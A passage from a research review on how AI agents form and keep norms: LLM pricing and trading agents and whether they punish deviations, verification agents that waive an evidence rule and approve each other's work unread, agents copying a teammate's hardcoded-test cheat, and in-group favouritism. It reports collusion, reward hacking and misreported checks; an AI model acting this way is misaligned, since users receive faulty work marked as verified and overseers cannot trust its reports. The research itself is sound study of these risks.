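Matching a price cut for a single period is enough to deter it, without a price war. But an unprofitable cut doesn't prove that a rival punished it, because a rival with no interest in deterrence also wipes out the gain. Tran and Yu call a response punishment only if it is stronger than that of a seller maximizing current profit and it makes the deviation unprofitable.

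They also tested placebo agents that had no reason to punish, such as a trader without rivals or a model told that only the current period counts. If a placebo behaves like the agents under test, enforcement doesn't explain the behaviour.

Another comparison multiplies all prices and costs by ten, as if the sellers had switched to a smaller currency unit. Sellers that understood the market would multiply their own prices by ten, whether they competed or colluded. A seller whose prices don't rise tenfold is following a rule tied to particular numbers.

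The method also has to detect punishment where it is known to exist. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to hold the monopoly price and to respond to a rival's price cut by charging the competitive price for one period. These sellers lowered their price by 1.72 for each unit of the rival's cut, and the rival lost money by cutting. The method was less successful in a trading market where each trader saw only the total of all orders. Traders told to punish often reacted to random orders there and showed no significant response to a real deviation.

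### What sellers learn from the rival they train against

Most of the training experiments use Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, its median price was 8.60, far above the monopoly price. It earned 13 percent of the competitive profit, and its prices did not respond to its rival's. Tran and Yu then trained it by reinforcement learning on groups of eight sessions, each 16 periods long. Each price receives credit for the profit in its own period and, with decreasing weight, in later ones. Training makes a price more likely if it receives more credit than the group's average. Because later profits count, the model could in principle learn that punishing a rival pays off even if it lowers profit at first.

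The training runs used three kinds of rival. In self-play, the rival was a copy of the model. The second kind was a program that plays tit-for-tat, charging whatever the model charged in the previous period. The third was a cheater, a program that charges the monopoly price but, from the third period on, undercuts it by 10 to 25 percent about half the time. After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself. The table shows one run for each kind of rival.

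| Trained against | Usual price with a copy | Profit (competitive = 1) | Copy's response per unit of a 10 percent cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. It still added 0.50 when all prices were ten times higher and the competitive markup was 4.73, so the markup was a habit. Copies never undercut each other systematically, so training did not reward responding to a cut. The forced cut slightly reduced the seller's profit even though no rival responded, because 1.50 was already close to the seller's most profitable price.

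The model learned to stay at the monopoly price against the tit-for-tat program, which matches every cut one period later. When two copies of the trained model play each other, both charge 2.00, twice their cost, and neither reacts when the other undercuts. A copy that cuts its price by 10 percent therefore gains an extra 0.39 of a competitive period's profit. In all three runs, the model had learned to comply but not to punish, and it keeps its price high because of its training against tit-for-tat, even though the other copy doesn't punish cuts.

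Against the cheater, the model learned to play tit-for-tat, copying its rival's last price. This is profitable because the cheater has often returned to the monopoly price by the time the model lowers its own, so the model wins customers. When two copies of the model play each other, the same rule protects their high price. If one cuts its price by 10 percent, the other matches the cut in full, and eight periods later the other's price is still down by 77 percent of the cut. The copy that cut its price therefore loses 0.18.

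A customer or regulator could not tell the last two pairs in the table apart, because both charge 2.00 in nearly every period and earn about one and a half times the competitive profit. The statistical method that Fish and colleagues used doesn't work when prices don't move. Tran and Yu also put one seller of each kind in the same market, and both again charged 2.00. The seller trained against tit-for-tat lost 0.49 when it had to cut its price, because the other seller matched the cut, while the seller trained against the cheater gained 0.40 when it had to cut.

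The copiers do not reliably enforce the high price. Tran and Yu trained nine models against the cheater, and a 10 percent price cut lost money in only four of the resulting pairs. In two of those four, the loss was just 0.06. In three other pairs, the price stayed at 2.00 but a cut was profitable, and in the remaining two, prices fell to cost or below in many sessions. Nine runs are too few to say how common enforcement would be (the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of runs with enforcement is 14 to 79 percent).

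Even in pairs that enforce the high price, cuts of up to 5 percent mostly raise the cutter's profit, while cuts of 20 percent lower it. The copies' price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so when one copy cuts to 1.90 and the other matches it, both earn more than before.

A 10 percent cut is close to the threshold. Under the demand formula, a seller gains 0.395 in a period when it charges 1.80 and its rival charges 2.00, and loses 0.434 when the prices are reversed. Two perfect copiers would swap prices every period. The seller that cut first would be 0.20 ahead after nine periods, but 0.18 behind if they alternated forever.

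Copying is an unusual punishment because the copiers match price increases as fully as price cuts. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, respond to an increase by lowering their prices. Tran and Yu still count copying as enforcement because it makes undercutting unprofitable. It resembles the fast price-matching at German petrol stations, but here we know that the model learned it to take advantage of a cheater, not to keep prices high.

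### A price war that the models hardly ever tried

Matching the cheating program's price did not stop it from cheating. A price war would have stopped it for ten periods, if the model had responded to a cheat with a price at least 0.1 below both the program's price and the competitive price. Each such price cut costs 27 percent of a competitive period's profit. Over a 16-period session, though, holding the monopoly price and responding to every cheat with a price war earns 5 percent more than matching.

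None of the nine runs learned to answer a cheat with a price war. Even with the delay between its cost and its benefit, a war early in a session would have earned more credit than matching the cut, by about one competitive period's profit. The obstacle was that the models hardly ever tried one, and this kind of training can only reinforce what a model already does now and then. In each run, they started a war in only 5 to 23 of roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. To match a cut, a model only has to repeat the rival's last price, which is in its prompt, but the price needed for a war appears nowhere in the prompt. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34", most of the trained models opened at 1.34 before anybody had cheated.

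Larger models fought no more often. Four untrained models from the same family, with up to 32 billion parameters, fought twice in 31,543 responses. Another training method, proximal policy optimization, also produced copiers. Raising the stakes didn't make the model fight either. Against a rival that cheated more often and more deeply, a policy of fighting would have earned 19 percent more than any alternative, but the model gave up on high prices and charged the competitive price.

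Q-learning sellers, which try prices at random, learned to fight the cheater in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed three million periods, about 30 times as many as the language models had. When the number of periods was closer to what the language models had, only one Q-learner in 50 learned to fight the cheater.

To check that lack of practice was the cause, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a cheat with a price war and credited it as if the model had chosen it. In all four runs, the model then learned to respond with price wars. By the end, it did so in 30 to 58 percent of its own responses, and the cheater undercut it far less often. When the researchers forced the wars but gave the model no credit for them, it did not learn to use them. When they forced the same low price when nobody had cheated, the model learned to charge it unprovoked but hardly ever used it as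 a punishment.

Most of these models learned to fight price wars in too few situations to protect a cartel of their own. In three of the four runs, the copies fought only in situations like those in training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or in the first few periods of a session. Once they had settled at 2.00, they matched a 10 percent cut for one period, and the cut was profitable. In the remaining run, the copies also fought at 2.00, and a seller that cut its price by 10 percent lost 2.17, about twelve times as much as it lost against the copier in the table. This readiness to fight is also risky for the sellers. In one of that pair's 40 sessions, prices drifted apart at the start and set off a war that ended with both sellers charging their cost.

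The agents in the berry game had to practise punishing violators before they could enforce a taboo. Sellers trained only with partners that never cheat get no such practice, so they may end up charging high prices that none of them would enforce.

### Traders who hold back

Traders who collude in a financial market trade less than they would if they competed. Tran and Yu used Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a standard model of such a market. In each period, two informed traders learn what an asset will be worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets a higher price when that total is larger. Informed traders who buy a lot therefore drive up the price they pay.

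Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than usual. If the two informed traders compete, each orders 0.71, the price rises by an average of 0.67 and each earns 0.24. If both hold back and order 0.53, the price rises by only 0.50 and each earns 0.27. If one then orders 0.80 while the other still orders 0.53, the first earns 0.30 and the other's profit falls to 0.20. The other would have to trade more aggressively in later periods to punish it.

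Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, reported that Q-learning traders hold back in this way, which makes the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. They found two reasons, depending on the market. If there is little random trading and many investors ignore news, a large price movement shows that somebody traded aggressively. The algorithms respond by trading aggressively themselves for a while. The economists call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

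In other markets, Dou and colleagues attribute the restraint to "artificial stupidity". An aggressive order loses a lot of money if the noise traders happen to trade in the same direction. The algorithm then sharply lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops placing it, so it gets no new results that could correct the estimate. If the order is lucky instead, the algorithm places it again, and later results correct the overestimate. Luck affects aggressive orders the most, so the algorithm tends to abandon them. Dou and colleagues concede that this may not be collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. Their own definition requires profits above the competitive level and an incentive to deviate at the others' expense, but it doesn't require that deviation be punished.

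Tran and Yu found the same learning bias and no enforcement in their main trading market. Across 600 simulated markets, Q-learning traders moved 86 percent of the way from the competitive level of trading to the cartel level. When one trader was forced to deviate, it gained 23 percent of a period's competitive profit, and its rivals did not respond. Traders that cared only about the current period held back even more, and so did a trader with no rival to collude with. When the algorithms could also update their estimates for orders they had not placed, the restraint disappeared.

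The evidence for punishment in quiet markets is mixed. With a tenth as much random trading, the rivals did respond in all five runs, and the response was significant in three. But deviating still gained about 1 percent of a period's profit, so the response was slightly too weak to deter it.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) reports effective punishment in a different trading game. Two agents each have to sell 100 units of an asset within ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both, so each is tempted to sell first. In all ten trained pairs, the agents learned to sell more slowly at first than competitors would, and both did better as a result. The researchers trained a new agent to find a more profitable schedule against this pattern, then forced one member of each pair to make that schedule's first trade. The partner responded by selling faster over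 the next four periods, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell.

In every pair, the deviator lost more from this than it had gained, whichever agent deviated. The punisher's own average payoff hardly changed, so the problem of who would bear the loss from punishing did not arise. The game had almost no random price movements, which fits the argument of Dou and colleagues that traders can enforce restraint only when they can tell from prices what the others did. However, a single forced trade, like a one-period discount, does not show whether a longer deviation would have been profitable.

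Language models did not punish deviations when they traded without instructions to punish. Two of Tran and Yu's 140 deviation tests with such traders showed a significant response, and about three would be expected by chance. Some of these traders looked collusive only because they ignored how much random trading there was. When random trading quadruples, informed traders should quadruple their orders, but a pair of Qwen3-8B traders increased theirs by only about a sixth. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, nearly the same behaviour scored −5.10 in the quieter market and 1.37 in the noisier one.

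### Written threats and actual responses

GPT-5.2 was the only pricing model that punished price cuts without being trained or told to. Tran and Yu gave it the prompt from Fish and colleagues that had produced the higher prices, and its sellers matched a 10 percent cut in full. But only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. In one session, prices settled so far above the monopoly level that the sellers earned less than they would have by competing.

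The price of 1.81 in the worked example comes from one of the two cartel-like sessions, in which a seller wrote in its plan that its aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu rebuilt this session and forced six price cuts. The rival matched every one, and in five cases both sellers then went straight back to their old price. Next they changed one sentence of the prompt so that only the current period's profit counted. With the same price history and written plan, the rival matched only 40 percent of a cut, about what a seller maximizing current profit would do.

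This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 matched price cuts for the sake of future profits, although it rests on four cuts in one session. It also means that an operator could stop the punishment with a single sentence telling the agent to ignore the future. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction.

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Open models did so in up to 16 percent of theirs but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price. In the trading market, Qwen3-8B traders that could message each other proposed acting together in about four fifths of their messages. More than half of the messages suggested trading more, the opposite of what a cartel needs. No message contained a threat, and the traders did not respond when one of them was made to deviate.

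Statistical patterns in prices can also mislead. Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to care only about the current period. Its price still followed its rival's last price twice as strongly as in Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 experiment, where the pattern had looked like punishment.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what nine models wrote with how they set prices. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately, but its stated reasoning did not match how it arrived at its prices. The model whose reasoning matched best also kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion. An overseer who relied on mentions of price wars would have flagged open models that never fought one and missed the small trained copiers, whose only output was a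 price.

### Limits of a one-period test

Tran and Yu trained models with at most 4 billion parameters for about 100,000 periods of play. Larger models trained for longer might discover punishments that these models never tried. The experiments covered two simplified markets, and GPT-5.2 was the only proprietary model in the pricing game, so they provide little evidence about newer models or agents that can negotiate.

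A test that cuts the price for only one period can also mislead. Agents that tolerate a single discount but punish repeated ones would look harmless. Agents that punish a single discount may still be vulnerable to a deviation planned over several periods, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed for Q-learning sellers.

The test also requires a market that the experimenter can copy. For agents already in use, a regulator would have to simulate the market, or force price changes in some real markets and compare them with similar markets left unchanged, which would give less precise results.

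## Agents that check each other's work and waive the rule

The outsiders in the pricing experiments were customers, but when one AI agent reviews another's code or checks its records, the outsider is the person who assigned the work and relies on the review. Two agents that approve each other's work without reading it can both score well while that person receives faulty work marked as checked.

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang built a game in 2026 to study this problem. Luo, Fu and colleagues reused the game in *PROVE* (2026) and reanalysed the original runs. They report that in 93.6 percent of runs across ten models, both agents came to accept each other's work without the evidence their instructions required.

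### A rule that neither agent can satisfy

Two agents play ten episodes and remember all the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, while the software logs every step. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log, with nothing cut or summarized. But a log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

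The scoring favours acceptance. Both agents earn 10 points if the verdict matches whether the work was right, whatever evidence the reviewer had. In Luo and colleagues' runs with the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the agents did 87 percent of their tasks correctly, so always accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and always rejecting earned 1.3. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right and write a private note for later. An agent that follows the rule usually learns that its verdict was wrong.

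All the Qwen agents followed the rule in the first episode. Both agents accepted in one of the ten pairs in the second episode, in six pairs in the fourth and in all ten in the sixth. On the same tasks, the ten models in the original runs colluded in from 14 percent of episodes (Gemma 4 31B) to 85 percent (Gemini 3.7 Flash). Luo and colleagues argue that more competent agents are under more pressure to collude, because a reviewer that rejects their work is wrong more often. That may be true of any one model, but it doesn't explain the range across models, since Gemma got slightly more of its tasks right than Gemini.

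Collusion sometimes began with an open agreement, as when a Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". More often, it began when one agent privately relaxed the rule. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reran the game with three models, and nine of the 45 colluding pairs it studied had started with an open agreement.

In the original runs, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote a private note loosening the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting such work switched to accepting it in the next episode 64 percent of the time after such a note, and 11 percent of the time after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97 percent and zero. The notes may not have caused the change, because the same feedback could have produced both the note and the verdict.

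The Qwen agents accepted 21 of 26 pieces of faulty work and 124 of 174 pieces of sound work, so their approval gave the user no reason to trust the work. Rejecting everything would not have separated good work from bad either, but the user would not have believed that the work had been checked. Cahyono considers it reasonable for agents to adapt to a rule they cannot follow, but thinks the problem is what they do after the reason for adapting is gone.

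### Stopping the reward

To study this, Cahyono ran a shorter version of the game with GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each agent could send two messages, and all the tasks involved checking code. Once both agents in a pair had accepted in two episodes, Cahyono saved the pair's whole history, then restarted from that point many times, changing one thing each time and usually running five more episodes. This method compares each pair with itself, as Tran and Yu did with cloned markets. The experiment used 15 saved histories per model and 1,325 runs in all.

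The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66 | 100 | 98 |
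| The same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to sustain it. GPT-6-Luna colluded less often when told that the reward had stopped, but only in 8 of its 15 histories, and the difference could be chance. Cahyono also deleted the instruction to maximize reward from GPT-6-Luna's prompt, and the pairs still colluded in 59 percent of episodes.

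The unexplained penalty should have been enough to change the mind of an agent that calculated its payoffs. Under the scoring rule, an agent that accepted sound work now gained 10 points and lost 10, so it did no better than if it had rejected the work. If the work was faulty, rejecting it was 20 points better. Refusing alone could therefore never leave an agent worse off. But the agents saw only a lower score. When both accepted sound work, they still received 10 points each, compared with the zero they remembered from episodes in which both had rejected it, so a pair that compared the two outcomes would have gone on colluding.

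The audit message told an agent that it had broken the policy by accepting work without the complete log. GPT-6-Luna's collusion then fell in all 15 histories. Since the penalty was the same size as before, the explanation must have caused the drop. The explanation had much less effect on the other two models.

Luo and colleagues show that penalizing only harmful mistakes is even harder. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the other agent's work is right with probability p, blind acceptance scores better on average than blind rejection unless λ is greater than (4p − 2)/(1 − p). This threshold is about 11 when p is 0.87 and 196 when p is 0.99, so a fixed penalty stops working as agents improve.

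Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depended on the evidence. A correct verdict based on the full log scored 1, a rejection without the log scored 0, and an acceptance without it scored −1. The training also rewarded agents for doing their own tasks correctly. The share of collusive episodes fell from 65 percent to 1 percent, although the game's feedback still marked the agents' rejections as wrong.

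### Whether anyone punishes a refusal

An agent in this game could enforce the waiver by rejecting the work of a partner that refuses to go along with it. If the work is right 87 percent of the time, the refuser would lose an average of 7.4 points. The punisher would lose just as much, because both agents receive the points for every correct verdict. The rejection would also look exactly like obeying the rule, so someone reading a log of verdicts could not tell retaliation from compliance.

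Cahyono's replacement experiment comes closest to a deviation test. It turned one agent in each pair into a newcomer by wiping its memory while keeping its name. After the reward stopped, the newcomers always refused to accept work without the log. Their partners still accepted work without it in 73 percent of verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference.

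If these agents had been accepting only because they expected acceptance in return or feared rejection, they should have stopped once their partner kept refusing. DeepSeek agents hardly reacted. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often than they had with their old partners, who had kept their acceptance rates at 88 and 100 percent. The verdicts could reflect retaliation, but they also fit the explanation Cahyono thinks is right, that the newcomer led its partner to apply the rule more often again.

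Experienced agents also showed no clear retaliation while the reward continued, accepting the newcomers' work 75, 99 and 81 percent of the time. In a similar test by Luo and colleagues, an untrained Qwen agent faced a trained one that nearly always refused. The untrained agent accepted in 69 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent when paired with another untrained agent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The refusers in these tests lost points because of the scoring rules, not because their partners penalized them. Neither experiment forced a single refusal and measured the response, so both could have missed weak or occasional retaliation.

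One of the trained agents did make its verdict depend on its partner's. After rejecting in seven episodes in a row, it wrote that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". It did so in the next episode, then went back to rejecting. This was an exchange of favours rather than a punishment, and it happened in one run.

In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna, colluding agents didn't protect each other from an auditor. The auditor asked each agent whether the full log had arrived, and if the agent honestly answered "no", its partner lost 10 points. The colluding agents answered honestly all 60 times, although they had just accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the full log.

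While the reward lasts, this norm needs no enforcement, because an agent does better by accepting, regardless of what its partner does. Once the reward stops, the norm persists only as a habit. Replacing one agent while the reward is on is a poor remedy, because the newcomer learns to accept from the same feedback. When Cahyono tried this, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Replacing both agents reduced this to 2 of 15 and 4 of 15, respectively. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run, whether one or both agents were replaced. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model.

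Collusion returns faster with an experienced partner mainly because that partner already accepts, so only the newcomer has to change. Only Gemini newcomers accepted clearly more often when paired with an experienced agent than when paired with another newcomer.

### How memory keeps the habit going

Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every history, but deleting only part of it often did not. GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped when they lost their past messages to each other and mostly stopped when they lost the reasons they had given for their verdicts. Deleting their private notes had little effect. DeepSeek pairs continued whichever part Cahyono removed. Gemini pairs without their past messages still colluded in 45 percent of episodes. Those that had begun with an open agreement continued 96 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the rest. The pairs with an open agreement had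 probably repeated it elsewhere, for instance in their reasons.

GPT-6-Luna agents needed to remember the reward to keep colluding. In a pilot with five histories, Cahyono stopped the reward and let the agents remember only their last five episodes. They colluded in 24 percent of the first five episodes and in none of the next five, when they could no longer remember any rewarded episodes. With full memory, the rate was 72 percent in both periods. A partner's recent acceptances were not enough to sustain the collusion, which is further evidence against enforcement by the partner.

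The agents were not just repeating their last verdict. Cahyono cut some histories off at a point before collusion began, so that they contained mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Nearly all the agents accepted at once. They also dropped the waiver when they no longer needed it. Cahyono told colluding pairs that complete logs could now get through, then planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none with DeepSeek and two with Gemini.

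This repair may work less well outside the experiment. According to the settings Cahyono lists, a script delivered the log, so the test shows that colluding agents read a log they receive, but not that they would send one. From the start, Luo and colleagues gave pairs of Qwen agents a channel that could carry the log and left it to the agents to send it. The complete log arrived in only half of the cases, and the checking agents accepted work without it in 47.5 percent of all verdicts. The figure was still 35 percent under a more lenient check that ignored formatting differences.

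The persistence also depends on the task. GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched a database instead of checking code still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice, but in only one of 25 when Cahyono told them it had stopped. These figures come from five histories, and all of Cahyono's pairs had started colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that take longer to start might stop more easily.

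An agent can also pick up a habit from another agent's record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that several older models kept to their assigned goal when they worked alone, but often abandoned it when they continued from the record of an agent that had already drifted from its goal.

### Learning from a teammate

The agents in the verification game learned from their scores to break the rule. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether a single message from a teammate could have a similar effect. The study used 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth member scripted by the researchers. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions defined leap years correctly, but a test expected 1900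 to be one. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, and the prompt added pressure by mentioning three failed attempts and criticism from the team lead.

In some teams, the scripted member announced that it had cheated and that everyone did so. In others, it announced that it had left the test failing and reported the problem, and in the rest it stayed silent. The researchers assigned these roles at random, which they cannot do with people's friends. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

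| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 45 | 98 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78 | 73 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 73 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All seven models | 62.9 | 55.7 | 66.2 |

Both overall effects are statistically significant, but most of the change came from one model, DeepSeek. Among 420 agents, a cheating teammate led to a net 14 more cheaters than a silent one, and DeepSeek accounted for 12 of the 14. An honest teammate led to 30 fewer cheaters than a silent one, and DeepSeek accounted for 20 of the 30. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the teammate's message because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed. Most Kimi agents had written the expected answer into their code before the teammate spoke.

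Some agents inferred a norm from the cheating teammate's message alone, without seeing anyone else follow it or anyone punished for breaking it. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 percent described cheating as normal or common practice after hearing from the teammate, compared with 3.4 percent when the teammate was silent. One Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", and others referred to the team's culture or established practice.

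The agents also did not enforce this norm, or the rule against cheating, on each other. In the 140 teams with a cheating teammate, the agents wrote only 11 chat messages. None expressed agreement with the cheating, and only two, both from Claude Opus 5.5, urged the teammate to admit it. The two Claude models usually mentioned the cheating in their final reports to the user, while the other models did so in at most 20 percent of reports. Ozer and colleagues told half of the teams that an auditor would read the chat, but this did not reliably make the agents report cheating more often.

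A system's approval of a cheat can influence agents far more than a teammate's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with similar tasks, mostly on GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. When the cheat was visible but unmarked, a chat message from the cheater endorsing it made almost no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 without), while a warning from an honest teammate cut the number who cheated to 18. When the check had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

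Agents carried the cheating into new work if the earlier conversation was still in their context. Vaid gave some agents a second problem without showing them any teammates' submissions. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated on it, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had not.

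## Favouritism between labelled groups of agents

Agents can learn from others whom to help, just as the agents that copied a cheating teammate learned what was acceptable. *In-group favouritism* means treating agents that share one's group label better than agents that don't. Agents with a different label become outsiders, and so do the people they work for, who may get less help, worse information or poorer offers.

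In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted people into meaningless groups, and they still gave more to members of their own group. Language models can show the same favouritism. An agent may respond to the label itself or copy what it has seen its group do. It may also expect a penalty for helping the other group, and only then would the favouritism be an enforced norm.

### Who receives the compliments

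*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) reports simulations of 20 agents that interacted for 500 turns. All the agents in a simulation used the same model, which was one of six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and there were 20 runs per condition. In each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose one of six actions: compliment it, cooperate with it, criticize it, gossip to it, offer it an alliance or reply neutrally. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and the other half to Tilon. The prompt contained no information about what the groups were or how to treat them.

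The simulation also scored how much each agent trusted each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1 that started at 0.5. When the labels were hidden, agents ended up trusting the two groups almost equally, with a difference of at most 0.008. When the labels were visible, agents of all six models trusted their own group more, by between 0.014 (OLMo) and 0.100 (Qwen3).

In one run, a Kappa agent met a Tilon agent and then, on its next turn, another Kappa agent. Although its trust in both was exactly 0.5, it greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the Kappa agent.

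Counting the agents' actions would not reveal this pattern. Llama agents gave compliments in about 85 percent of turns whether or not they could see the labels, and no action's share changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. But when labels were visible, they complimented about 91 percent of partners from their own group and 79 percent of the others. None of the six models criticized or gossiped more, so the out-group lost help rather than being attacked. The in-group did not always gain. Falcon agents trusted their own group as much as they had with hidden labels (0.67) and the other group less (0.62).

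Lee's main prompt repeated the group labels up to 21 times per turn, but mentioning them only twice still produced 34 to 80 percent as much bias. The agents referred to the groups in 7 to 30 percent of their stated reasons. Qwen3 justified neutral replies with reasons such as "we are from rival groups", although the prompt had not described the groups as rivals.

Agents in this simulation had no reason to fear punishment for helping the other group. Complimenting an outsider raised trust between the two agents, just as complimenting a fellow member did, and no agent penalised it.

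### How much of the gap comes from the trust rules

The final trust scores depend on rules that Lee wrote as well as on the models' choices. A compliment raises both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, and a neutral reply leaves it unchanged. With 20 agents there are 190 pairs, so each pair meets an average of 2.6 times in 500 turns. For Llama, a gap of 11.9 percentage points in compliments should produce a trust gap of about 0.119 × 0.15 × 2.6, or 0.047. The actual gap was 0.033, probably because trust cannot rise above 1, which a pair reaches after four compliments.

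The expected gap would be half as large if a compliment raised only the giver's trust, and a third as large if it added 0.05 instead of 0.15. The finding about the models is the 12-point difference in who received compliments, which the trust score converts into another unit.

Lee also attributes about half of the effect to the recipient's response, but estimates that each percentage point adds 0.012 to the trust gap. That estimate is too high for this experiment, because it would put Llama's gap at 0.14. The paper's own check comes closer because it uses a difference of 5.3 percentage points, which comes from a separate condition. In that condition, agents could cooperate or offer alliances in only two of every ten turns. This scarcity did not significantly increase the bias in any model, and Llama's trust gap shrank to 0.009.

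The gap was still growing when the simulations ended. Agents could see their trust scores, so early differences may have influenced later choices, but a steady preference can explain most of the growth without this feedback, because it adds a little to the gap at every meeting.

### Factions that follow the label

Agents that run on the same model might favour each other because they write and reason alike. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separated this possibility from the effect of the label. They grouped 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families and varied what the agents knew about each other. The agents either had to agree on a leader or voted to remove one another until only a few remained. In each round, every agent voted and sent its choice, with a short message, to two peers. No agent gained anything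 if its own family did well.

The researchers tracked whose suggestions each agent adopted and looked for factions. They scored how closely the factions matched the labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Without labels, the score never exceeded 0.08. When agents could see each other's model family, the score was 0.24 to 0.53 in the elections and 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal votes. When the researchers announced false model families, the factions followed the false names. Factions also formed around meaningless colour labels, with a score as high as 0.95.

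Labelled groups needed more rounds and succeeded in 81 percent of cooperative tasks, compared with 96 percent for groups without labels. Splitting into factions was therefore a bad norm even for the factions' own members. The score measures whom agents listened to, so it does not show that they voted to remove members of other families or penalised anyone for listening to the wrong side.

### What agents have seen their group do

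An agent loses nothing by giving a compliment or adopting a vote. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether labels matter as much when being generous means giving up points the agent could keep. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and saw a log of the allocations that involved it. It then made a series of separate test decisions. In one version it had to give all ten points away, and in the other it could keep some.

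Favouritism here is the points an agent gives the in-group candidate minus the points it gives the out-group candidate. The table shows GPT-4.1, which is fairly typical, and three models that behaved differently.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label alone, costless | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Effect of the label alone, costly | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
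| Added by ten rounds of real history, costly | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Favouritism after a scripted history in which each group favours itself | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| ... everyone divides points equally | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ... the agent's own group favours the other | −6.4 | −6.7 | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| ... each group favours itself, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous | −1.6 | −7.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 |

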